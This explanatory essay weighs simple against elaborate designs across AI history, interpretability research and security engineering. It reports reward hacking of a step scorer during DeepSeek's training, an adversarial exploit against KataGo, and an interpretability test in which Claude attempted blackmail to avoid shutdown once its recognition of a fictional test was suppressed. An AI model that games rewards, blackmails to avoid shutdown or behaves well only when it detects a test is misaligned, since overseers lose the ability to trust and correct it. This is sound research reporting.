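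In Stockfish's later history, learning beat human knowledge at judging chess positions, but a simpler overall design did not win. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions, and they later removed their hand-written evaluation. But they kept a search full of hand-tuned shortcuts for skipping unpromising moves. This mixed design then won a long run of computer championships against Leela Chess Zero, a simpler open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

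### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as though their computing power will stay fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available. Search and learning can use it, and they overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

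Sutton's claim is about methods that make good use of more computation, though people often shorten it to "simple designs win". A simple method that cannot use more computation gains nothing when computers get faster. For example, a rule of always capturing the most valuable chess piece available plays no better on a supercomputer than on a phone. A complicated method, on the other hand, can use computation very well. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build only the methods for discovering that complexity.

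Sutton's chess example shows that a system can win through computation without being simple. He describes the approach that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 as "simpler" than its rivals. That system, IBM's Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips. But it evaluated those positions using about 8,000 features, which engineers had tuned with a grandmaster's help.

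### Rodney Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Fred Brooks of "No Silver Bullet") replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but move it to the network architecture, the choice and labelling of data, and the training procedure. A fair comparison should count all of this work, along with the cost of the computation.

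Rodney Brooks's main example was convolutional networks, the standard image recognisers of the time. Their designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. The network slides one small filter across the whole image, so a filter of 3 by 3 pixels needs only 9 learned numbers. A layer with a separate connection from every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every point of an output the same size would need 50,176², or about 2.5 billion. Brooks thought that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere would take enormously more computation.

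In 2020 Google researchers tested something close to this with the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and largely learns how they relate. With about a million training images, it did worse than good convolutional networks. With 300 million, it did slightly better than the best of them and took less computation to train. So the knowledge built into convolutional networks was useful but not essential, as Sutton would expect. But someone had to collect and label the 300 million images, the kind of work Rodney Brooks said the effort would shift to.

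He also predicted that this approach would become unsustainable as training costs rose and chips improved more slowly. That has not happened so far, because companies have spent far more than he expected.

### A training pipeline from 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an unusually detailed account of how it built its reasoning model R1, first in January 2025 and then in *Nature* that September. The main stages were:

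1. Filter a large body of text and train a network on 14.8 trillion tokens to predict what comes next. Each of the network's main layers contains 256 specialised parts, of which 8 are active for any token.
2. Train the network further on longer texts, in two steps, so that it can handle up to 128,000 tokens at once.
3. Show it a few thousand readable worked solutions.
4. Give it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and reward correct answers. An extra reward encourages it to reason in a single language.
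5. Have the resulting model produce many solutions, and keep about 600,000 that are correct and readable. Add about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and retrain the network from stage 2 on the whole collection.
6. Reward correct answers again, now together with scores from other models trained to judge whether an answer is helpful and harmless.

Rodney Brooks's description fits this well, because people chose the architecture, the filters, the order of the stages and every reward. Sutton's description fits too, since nobody wrote rules for solving equations the way Lenat's staff would have. Both can fit because Brooks counts all the human work, while Sutton counts only the knowledge about the task.

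DeepSeek also trained a simpler model, R1-Zero, by taking the network of stage 2 and rewarding it for correct answers in a fixed format. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The full pipeline reached 79.8%, so the extra stages added very little for mathematics. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which some of the extra stages were meant to fix. The reward for using one language slightly lowered R1's scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to follow.

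The January version also described two more elaborate methods that DeepSeek had abandoned. One scored every step of a solution instead of only the answer, but steps were hard to define and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. The other was a search modelled on AlphaGo's. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while R1 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000, and DeepSeek could not train a network that judged unfinished solutions well enough to guide the search.

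### Missing failures and the wrong kind of success

Few companies report their failures as DeepSeek did, which limits what can be learned from the history. Suppose, hypothetically, that five famous AI systems have simple designs and three have elaborate ones. If researchers tried 100 designs of each kind, simple ones succeeded 5% of the time and elaborate ones 3%. But simple designs are easier to try, so researchers may have tried more of them. If they tried 1,000 simple designs and 100 elaborate ones, the success rates were 0.5% and 3%, and someone choosing a single design would have had a better chance with an elaborate one.

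Nobody knows how many simple and elaborate AI designs have failed. A simple idea that fails in an afternoon seldom leads to a publication, whereas Cyc failed over decades and produced many reports. A few failures of simple designs did become well known. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which approached every problem by comparing the current situation with the goal and looking for an action that would reduce the difference. It solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but did not extend to real problems. Lenat used programs like it as evidence that no elegant theory of intelligence would work.

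Judgments about simple designs can also depend on when they are made. In 1970, and again in the late 1990s, neural networks looked like a simple idea that had failed. A history written at either time would have supported the opposite conclusion from one written today.

The designs that prevailed in this history also did so on capability. DeepMind selected its Go programs for winning games, and a program can win nearly all its games while having a serious flaw that ordinary opponents never expose. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find such flaws in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns largely as AlphaGo Zero did and plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could beat it. It set up a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to recognise as being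 in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Other programs of this type had the same weakness, which years of play against strong opponents had not exposed.

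## What brains and trained networks show about intrinsic complexity

Nobody could have found KataGo's blind spot by reading its network, which is a list of millions of learned numbers. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, asked whether a capable system could have been readable.

### Whether capable systems had to be opaque

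A capable system has to know a vast number of facts like Byrnes's example, that tires are usually black. If programmers write these facts into the source code, as Cyc's staff tried to do, the code becomes so long that nobody can follow it. The entry for tires alone would have to mention that some are not black and that muddy ones do not look black. If programmers leave the facts out, the source code must be a learning algorithm that discovers them from data. That algorithm might be short and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a model Yudkowsky considers inscrutable. Byrnes could not work out what alternative to these two approaches Yudkowsky had in mind.

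The example shows that a knowledgeable system has to contain a lot of information, but people might still be able to read it. An encyclopedia is also long, and anyone can look up "tire" in it. One commenter suggested that a learning algorithm could have stored its knowledge similarly, as separate concepts in a known format, each with a known job. People could then inspect any concept that worried them, even if there were a billion concepts. Another commenter, who had worked with veterans of the 1980s boom in rule-based AI, thought the task itself rules this out, because a system that takes in a huge number of measurements, weighs them in a complicated way and returns probabilities will end up as something like a giant matrix.

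A third participant gave up on readable knowledge and asked only for readable goals. AIXI keeps the two apart, because its hypotheses about the environment are programs and its reward is a separate number. The participant hoped researchers would find a similar division inside trained networks and replace the goal with a readable one. But a goal has to refer to things in the world. If the goal is "bring about more of concept number 4,117", as in Carlsmith's picture of a numbered list of concepts, people also need to read concept 4,117.

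Builders could instead restrict how they make a system. Someone who writes a program in a suitable formal language can often prove that it is secure, but proving even small things about an arbitrary program from the internet is very hard. Even a short program can be hard to prove things about. For example, nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, which says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The commenter who made this comparison thought that methods that never produce such hard-to-analyze systems probably exist, but doubted that the resulting systems would look like GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

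### Wyeth on elegant learners

A few months before Byrnes's post, Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory behind AIXI, questioned whether an elegant learning algorithm would be any safer. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he presented as speculation, he wrote that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is probably possible, but he expected it to modify itself as it learns until it looks like noise.

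Besides Legg's and Blum's theorems, Wyeth relied on the fact that a perfectly compressed file has no pattern left in it, since any remaining pattern could be used to shorten the file further. If understanding the world means compressing it, the contents of a very capable mind should look random to anyone who lacks the machine that runs them.

Today's networks are far from that limit. Developers can usually round each of a network's numbers from 16 bits to 8, and often to 4, with little loss of ability, so the original file was at least two to four times as long as necessary. Current networks must therefore be hard to read for some other reason.

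Wyeth's point about safety does not depend on compression. An algorithm is safe only if it optimises something safe, and a complicated algorithm that optimises the same thing may be about as safe. Being short also does not make an algorithm's target obvious. The rule for training a transformer is just to reduce the error in predicting the next token, but training can produce a system that pursues another goal. Wyeth suspected that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem.

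He still expected a deeper theory to help, because designers could remove unnecessary parts and choose the target more wisely. One commenter agreed that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures. For example, designers might ensure that nobody can sway an agent by promising an enormous reward with a tiny probability. But a safe design has to rule out every failure, and the commenter added that understanding a system often means only knowing how it will kill you.

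### The genome and the brain

With brains, we can roughly compare an inherited design with the finished system. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* starts with the obvious calculation. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so requiring 2 bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If recording each synapse takes one byte, half for its strength and half for which nearby cell it reaches, the wiring takes 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times as much as the genome. Samuel Diamond, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology research centre in New York, puts the ratio at 400,000.

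The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could list every connection between its nerve cells. The worm has 302 of these cells, so a table with a yes or no for every possible connection takes 302², or about 91,000, bits, and its genome holds up to 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for generating them, with experience or chance determining the rest.

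Diamond's article describes a 2024 study in which Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a trained artificial network's connections into a far smaller set of rules, then used the rules to build a new network. The new network could do nearly as well as the original before any training of its own. A short description can therefore produce useful wiring, at least for the tasks they tried.

The 775-megabyte figure is only a rough upper limit on the size of the brain's inherited design. It is probably much too high, because the genome also encodes every other organ and the workings of each cell, and much of it may do nothing. Two estimates on LessWrong put the part that builds the brain at 25 and 7.5 megabytes.

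But DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. One commenter argued that interpreting DNA, which includes folding proteins, is more complex than the DNA. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell is a reference machine that may have the right commands built in. Another commenter replied that interpretation cannot create a useful design from nothing. If a desired arrangement takes 100 bits to specify and a builder can choose only the starting seed, the builder must try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds on average. This reply is persuasive about the laws of physics, which nobody tuned for building brains, but less so about the egg cell, which evolved together with the DNA and which people also inherit.

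The limit also doesn't apply to what an adult knows. Young children form many more synapses than they keep, and experience affects which ones survive. The genome is thus comparable to a learning algorithm and the adult brain to a trained system, though the genome may contain much more than a way to learn.

Researchers disagree about how much more. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) describes two views. According to the evolved-modules view, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised, the mind consists of many inherited programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Minsky and Pinker hold a similar position. According to the universal-learner view, which Cannell favours, people inherit the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain, and a small library of simple circuits, and they learn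 everything else.

Cannell's best evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the same kind of pattern detectors as the normal visual region, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well. Similarly, some blind people who navigate by echoes process them largely in brain regions that normally handle vision. But anatomists find the same functions in the same places in nearly everyone's brain, which Cannell acknowledged seems to favour evolved modules.

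The size of the genome does not show whether the brain uses a single learning algorithm or thousands of special mechanisms, because there is room for either. At 40 bytes a line, 25 megabytes is enough for about 600,000 lines of code, a thousand times the length of nanoGPT. Cannell thinks evolution favours short designs because they are easier to find and copy, but he admits that these pressures are difficult to quantify.

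### One algorithm for addition, or hundreds of rules

In an artificial network, unlike a brain, researchers can measure and change every number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used this to work out exactly how a small transformer does addition. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. For a long time the network got only its training examples right. Then its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly, a phenomenon called grokking.

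The trained network does the following:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes 360° × k × a/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It adds the two angles with the formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what remains. The result is 1, the highest possible value, only if c is correct.

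On a clock with k = 1, for example, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is 2.

With 113 numbers and k = 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score cos(360°/113), or about 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's score of 1. The network avoids this problem by using several frequencies at once, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), such networks used between three and eight frequencies.

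Nanda and colleagues also found that the algorithm developed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose only when further training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering.

A programmer would write this calculation as `(a + b) % 113`. The network's method is also exact and can be written as a short list, but few people would have thought of it, so researchers looking for a familiar algorithm would have missed it.

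Training also finds other solutions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the work of Zhong and colleagues, who called this algorithm the "clock". They found that other networks use a different one, the "pizza", which averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. Some networks run several algorithms in parallel. Trigonometry still seems to suit the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different type of network, which takes in and produces pictures of the numbers.

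Large language models do ordinary arithmetic much less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it short problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced parts of its internal state with values from other problems to see which parts affected the answer. About 200 units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to solve such problems.

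Most of these units follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others react to odd numbers or to one of the inputs. No single unit calculates the answer, but many rules each raise the right number's score a little. For example, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 and a rule for answers that end in 8 together leave only 158, 168 and 178, and one more range can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". It began to form early in training, so it did not replace a neater method.

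The small network was trained only on modular addition, whereas Llama had to learn arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, where exact answers rarely lowered its loss by much. This may explain the difference, although neither study tested it. Either way, the larger model did not learn a simple mechanism for a problem with a one-line solution, so its complexity here was accidental in Fred Brooks's sense.

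### Networks trained to be readable

If some of a network's complexity is accidental, a different training method might remove it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest connections to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit was then connected to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

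The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation has begun, and another records which type of mark opened it. Near the end of the quotation, the model uses the first unit's signal to locate the opening and copies the type that the second unit recorded.

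This partly supports the commenter who thought that a learning algorithm could store its knowledge in a legible format. But for a model of a given size, removing more connections made it easier to read and worse at predicting code. Larger models did better on both counts, although Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero connections. Kimi K2 has more than ten thousand times as many parameters. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely to ever match the best systems. The researchers have therefore begun training sparse models to imitate dense ones, so that people can study the copy instead, but the results are preliminary.

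### A shared workspace

A mostly unreadable model may still have a readable part. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea from a theory of the human brain in which many specialised processes work unconsciously and share a few results through a common workspace.

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change to this state would make the model more likely, on average over 1,000 texts, to produce that token immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses these results to list the words that a given state makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it ever produces them.

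In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

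About 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the internal state. Yet when the researchers suppressed the strongest patterns, the model's accuracy on reasoning problems that combine two facts fell almost to zero, though it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions.

Anthropic asked outside experts to respond to the study and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the main experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and got similar results. He had expected something like this because, if many circuits need to use the concept "basketball", it is efficient to represent it the same way for all of them, just as good programmers give the parts of a program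 a common interface. He was less convinced by the finer details. Three researchers at Eleos AI Research and a colleague from Rethink Priorities pointed out that the study found no clearly separate modules for a workspace to connect. The rest of the model may be a tangle of very different kinds of circuits.

The workspace also offers a partial test of the hope that people could read a system's goals without reading all its knowledge. The researchers put Claude in an invented situation where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. Some of the model's good behaviour had depended on recognising a test, and the researchers could see this in the part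 of the model they could read.

### The bias toward simple functions

Training also seems to favour simple rules. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues measured this on their 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no rules for seven-bit strings. When researchers set a network's parameters at random and record which rule it follows, a few rules turn up again and again, and these are the ones whose 128 answers compress most. If every rule were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly include no repeats.

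The number of possible rules grows exponentially with complexity, so a weak bias toward simple rules would have little effect on what a neural network learns. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias in neural networks is strong enough to offset this growth. When they weakened it by starting networks with larger random parameters, the networks were worse at learning simple rules.

The bias helps only with data that are simple in a similar sense, but an earlier paper from the same group, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), notes that many real datasets are. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but pictures of any one digit vary in only about 7 to 13 independent ways. For data with less structure, the bias probably does harm. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested this by having a program design activation functions for particular tasks. For images,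 the best ones were almost the same as ReLU and similar functions already in use. For tables of data and the kind of arithmetic that produces grokking, functions that favoured more complex rules did better.

The measurements concern what a network computes, and the mechanism that computes a simple rule can still be unreadable. A network with a trillion parameters could answer "yes" to everything, and no one would guess this from its parameters. The bias may also favour the wrong rule, as it might in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example.

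### Whether the methods find only simplicity

Researchers may keep finding simple mechanisms because they look where such mechanisms are likely to be. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems the model had answered correctly. They defined their types of rule after looking at the units, and counted a unit as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped with the rule's predictions by more than 60%. By this definition, 91% of the important units followed a rule, but a stricter definition would have given a lower figure. The Jacobian lens shows only concepts that a single token can name. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack a workspace or the lens fails there.

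Modular addition is also a favourable case. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers on Modular Polynomials* (2024) notes that other calculations of this type would be hard to analyse exactly, because not all of them have a neat mathematical solution that researchers can recognise.

But these methods produce simpler explanations for some networks than for others. Gao and colleagues got much larger circuits when they applied the same search to dense models instead of sparse ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that one procedure explained a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero connections in sparse models and far fewer in dense ones. A method that produced simple explanations regardless of the network would have produced them for both kinds of model.

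An explanation is also more credible if it predicts something not yet observed. One of Gao's circuits tracks whether a list in Python sits inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this explanation is right, the model should sometimes miss the nesting in long lists, because the same number of brackets spread over more text gives a lower average. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, whose own circuits nobody had explained.

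Gurnee and colleagues ran a comparable check without their lens. They fed the model a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the internal state changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This was the same depth at which they had located the start of the workspace with the lens.

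These checks are good evidence that the simple mechanisms exist, but they don't show that the rest of the network is simple. At least 90% of the variation in Claude's internal state lies outside the patterns the lens picks out, and the 20 tasks in the sparse-network study each have only two possible answers. The unexplained part could matter most for safety. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the workspace if training had reinforced it until it became automatic, as grammar is. An auditor who read only the workspace would then miss it.

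## What security and safety engineering show about simple designs

Computer security engineers have long dealt with dangerous flaws that never show up in ordinary use. They usually advise making the critical part of a system small enough for people to check all of it.

### Economy of mechanism

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing the parts of a computer that control who can read or change its data. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Users will probably notice if a program prints a wrong total, but normal use won't reveal a mistake that lets strangers open a private file, because ordinary users don't try to open files they have no right to see. Someone has to find such mistakes by reading the software line by line, which is only practical if there isn't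 much of it. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching from this list in *Principles*.

The same list recommends some extra parts. Where feasible, a lock should need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or breach of trust can open it. The list also advises designers to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Mistakes in such rules tend to keep out people who should get in, and those people will complain. If the rules instead listed whom to keep out, mistakes would tend to let people in without anyone complaining.

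The computer scientist Tony Hoare made a more general case for simplicity in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1980). He said designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. He thought the simple way was far harder and compared it to discovering the laws of physics, as MIRI's defender did on LessWrong.

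Hoare had learned this from a failure. In the 1960s he was in charge of new software for the Elliott 503 computer. Its compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, processed two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the existing one. The company abandoned the project after more than 30 person-years of work. A senior manager told Hoare that he had let his programmers do things he didn't understand. Hoare stopped allowing this, and his teams began to deliver on time. But he also made the teams smaller and rejected any feature that would take over three months, so his experience doesn't show which change helped most.

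Hoare came to prefer a longer program if the extra text helped the computer detect errors. The programming language ALGOL 60 made programmers declare every variable before using it. In 1963 Hoare relayed a request from customers to relax this rule, but his colleagues persuaded him that the repetition catches mistakes, such as a misspelled name.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. A microkernel contains only the code that needs this control and leaves other jobs, such as running the network card, to ordinary programs. Researchers in Sydney wrote a microkernel called seL4, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 they finished a proof that the C code does what its specification says for every possible input.

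The paper *seL4* (2010) uses a short piece of code to explain why tests can't establish this:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

Testing the code with x = 4 and y = 2, and then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs every part of it without an error, but it divides by zero if x = 0 and y = −1. A tester would soon find this case, but nobody can be sure of finding every such case in a large program. The proof covers every case and rules out crashes, endless loops and writing past the end of an array, which attackers often exploit to insert their own code.

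Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, reports that the proof covers 7,500 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2009) attributed 12 of these to verifying the kernel and 10 to building the mathematical tools, and estimated that repeating the verification would take 6. The team found about 460 errors, 160 of them in the C code and about 150 each in the design and the specification.

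At the same rate, the Linux kernel, with over 30 million lines of code, would need more than 800 million lines of proof. It would probably need even more, because every part of a kernel has to be checked against every condition that must always hold. The seL4 team proved about 80 of these conditions, such as that a list's links point to the right places. A kernel with twice as many parts and twice as many conditions would have four times as many combinations to check.

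The team therefore simplified the kernel's behaviour as well as reducing its size. They verified a single-processor version, allowed interruptions only at a few chosen points, and left memory allocation decisions to programs outside the kernel. But small code is not necessarily simple. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, note that the parts left in a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

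seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust, including:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors)
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the hardware, including its handling of caches, which are small, fast copies of memory
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor
- for the proof that secrets don't leak, the absence of leaks through channels that the model leaves out, such as the time an operation takes.

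The last assumption has proved important. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secrets by measuring the side effects of work a processor does in advance. They affected most computers then in use. The attacks did not invalidate the seL4 proof, which had never covered timing.

A computer program checks every step of seL4's 200,000 lines of proof, so people don't have to read them. The program's designers kept the code that people must trust to a minimum. The part that people must judge for themselves is fairly short and consists of the specification, the assumptions and the checking program.

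### Qubes

Qubes, a desktop operating system that Joanna Rutkowska and her colleagues released in 2012, takes a similar approach but lets people keep using large, ordinary programs. It puts different activities in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Someone can do their banking in one and open email attachments in another. A malicious attachment may take over the virtual machine it was opened in, but it shouldn't be able to reach the bank account.

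The separation depends mainly on Xen, a program of a few hundred thousand lines that runs the virtual machines. The whole system is more complex than an ordinary desktop because it runs several operating systems at once, but much less of it has to be correct to keep the bank account safe.

Xen is still too large for anyone to check completely. In 2015 the Qubes team warned that a flaw in Xen let a virtual machine take over the whole computer. The flaw had been in the code for about seven years. The team later switched most virtual machines to a mode that relies more on the processor and less on Xen's code. Shrinking the critical part from millions of lines to hundreds of thousands probably removes many flaws, but it doesn't give the kind of assurance that seL4's developers got from checking almost everything.

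### Complexity that the task requires

NASA's *Study on Flight Software Complexity* (2009), led by Daniel Dvorak of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found that spacecraft software had grown about tenfold every decade. The Viking and Voyager probes of the 1970s used a few thousand lines of code, and the rovers that landed on Mars in 2004 used more than half a million. The study traced much of this growth to the missions' requirements. For example, a radio signal takes minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a lander has to steer and handle faults by itself.

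This is essential complexity, in Fred Brooks's sense. The study also found accidental complexity, and it advised engineers to ask for the reason behind each requirement, because some had none. An engineer can often simplify a spacecraft most by persuading scientists to ask for less. But if the engineer leaves out a function the mission needs, people on the ground may have to do that work by hand, which can cause other errors.

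David Parnas's *Why software jewels are rare* makes a similar point about commercial software. The language designer Niklaus Wirth had blamed bad design for the growth of programs. Parnas answered that customers also want a new product to open their old files and work with the equipment they already own. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Engineering Sermon 1*, a set of lecture notes, that simplicity is "an absolute good, not a tradeoff".

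### Redundancy and its limits

Engineers also add spare parts to make systems more reliable. If a flight computer fails on one flight in 1,000 and an independent spare fails equally often, both fail on only one flight in a million. However, the two computers may fail for the same reason. If 5% of failures affect both, they fail together on about one flight in 20,000. That is 20 times less often than a single computer fails, but about 50 times more often than if the failures were independent.

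The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers on its first flight in 1996. About 37 seconds after the engine started, both tried to store a number that was too large for the space allotted to it. The spare failed first, so it could not take over when the main computer failed a fraction of a second later, and the rocket broke up. The calculation that produced the number had no use after lift-off, but engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, which flew a different path. Removing that unnecessary calculation would have saved the rocket.

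Giving the spare different software helps, but less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. A safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. For example, the designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates at the bottom of its vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

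A safeguard is worthwhile only if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a safeguard would prevent 90% of these accidents. The safeguard reduces the total risk only if its own chance of causing a serious accident is below 9 in 10,000 a year. Airliners carry spare engines, hydraulic systems and computers and rarely crash, so Perrow's objection doesn't hold everywhere. But airlines have learned from many millions of flights which safeguards work, and the builders of a new kind of AI have no such record.

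### Fewer assumptions

In 2017 Yudkowsky applied ideas from computer security to AI in two fictional dialogues. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral, a security expert, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, how a computer should store passwords. Amber suggests encrypting the password file and hiding the key elsewhere. Coral objects that the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding seven keys would hardly help, because someone who can read two of them from the disk can probably read them all.

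Coral's solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer scrambles what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file no longer gets a password that works.

Amber concludes that the better defence makes the system simpler. Coral says this is almost right, but the defence simplifies the reasoning about the system, not the system itself. The computer performs an extra function, but its security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Coral would still protect the file, in case someone has secretly broken the hash. She wants one defence that should work by itself, and would add others behind it only if they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack.

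Coral adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one. If two independent assumptions each have a 95% chance of being true, an argument that needs both has about a 90% chance of holding. An argument that needs only one assumption, with an 80% chance of being true, is simpler but less reliable.

The dialogue also explains why testing gives little protection against an intelligent opponent. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰ values. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make a program misbehave, random testing will almost certainly miss them all, but someone who understands the program may find one. Coral thinks the danger comes from the search itself, not from who does it. An AI that searches for ways to reach its goal could find rare failures in the same way.

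Yudkowsky therefore advises developers to build an AI that stops after a set amount of improvement and waits for a programmer's approval, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it will improve. This resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access by default. The automatic stop removes the assumption that people can react in time but adds the assumption that the measure of improvement works.

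In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that developers can't add security at the end, because they have to build it into every part an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with. OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code or keep that many assumptions in mind.

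One commenter offered Qubes as a counterexample because it runs large, insecure programs and relies on a much smaller part to contain them. Another pointed out that banks tolerate some fraud because stopping it would cost more than they lose. This can be sensible when losses are limited. Coral agrees that developers can fix bugs as they appear if a failure wouldn't destroy anything important, but she would not say this of an AI that could do irreversible harm.

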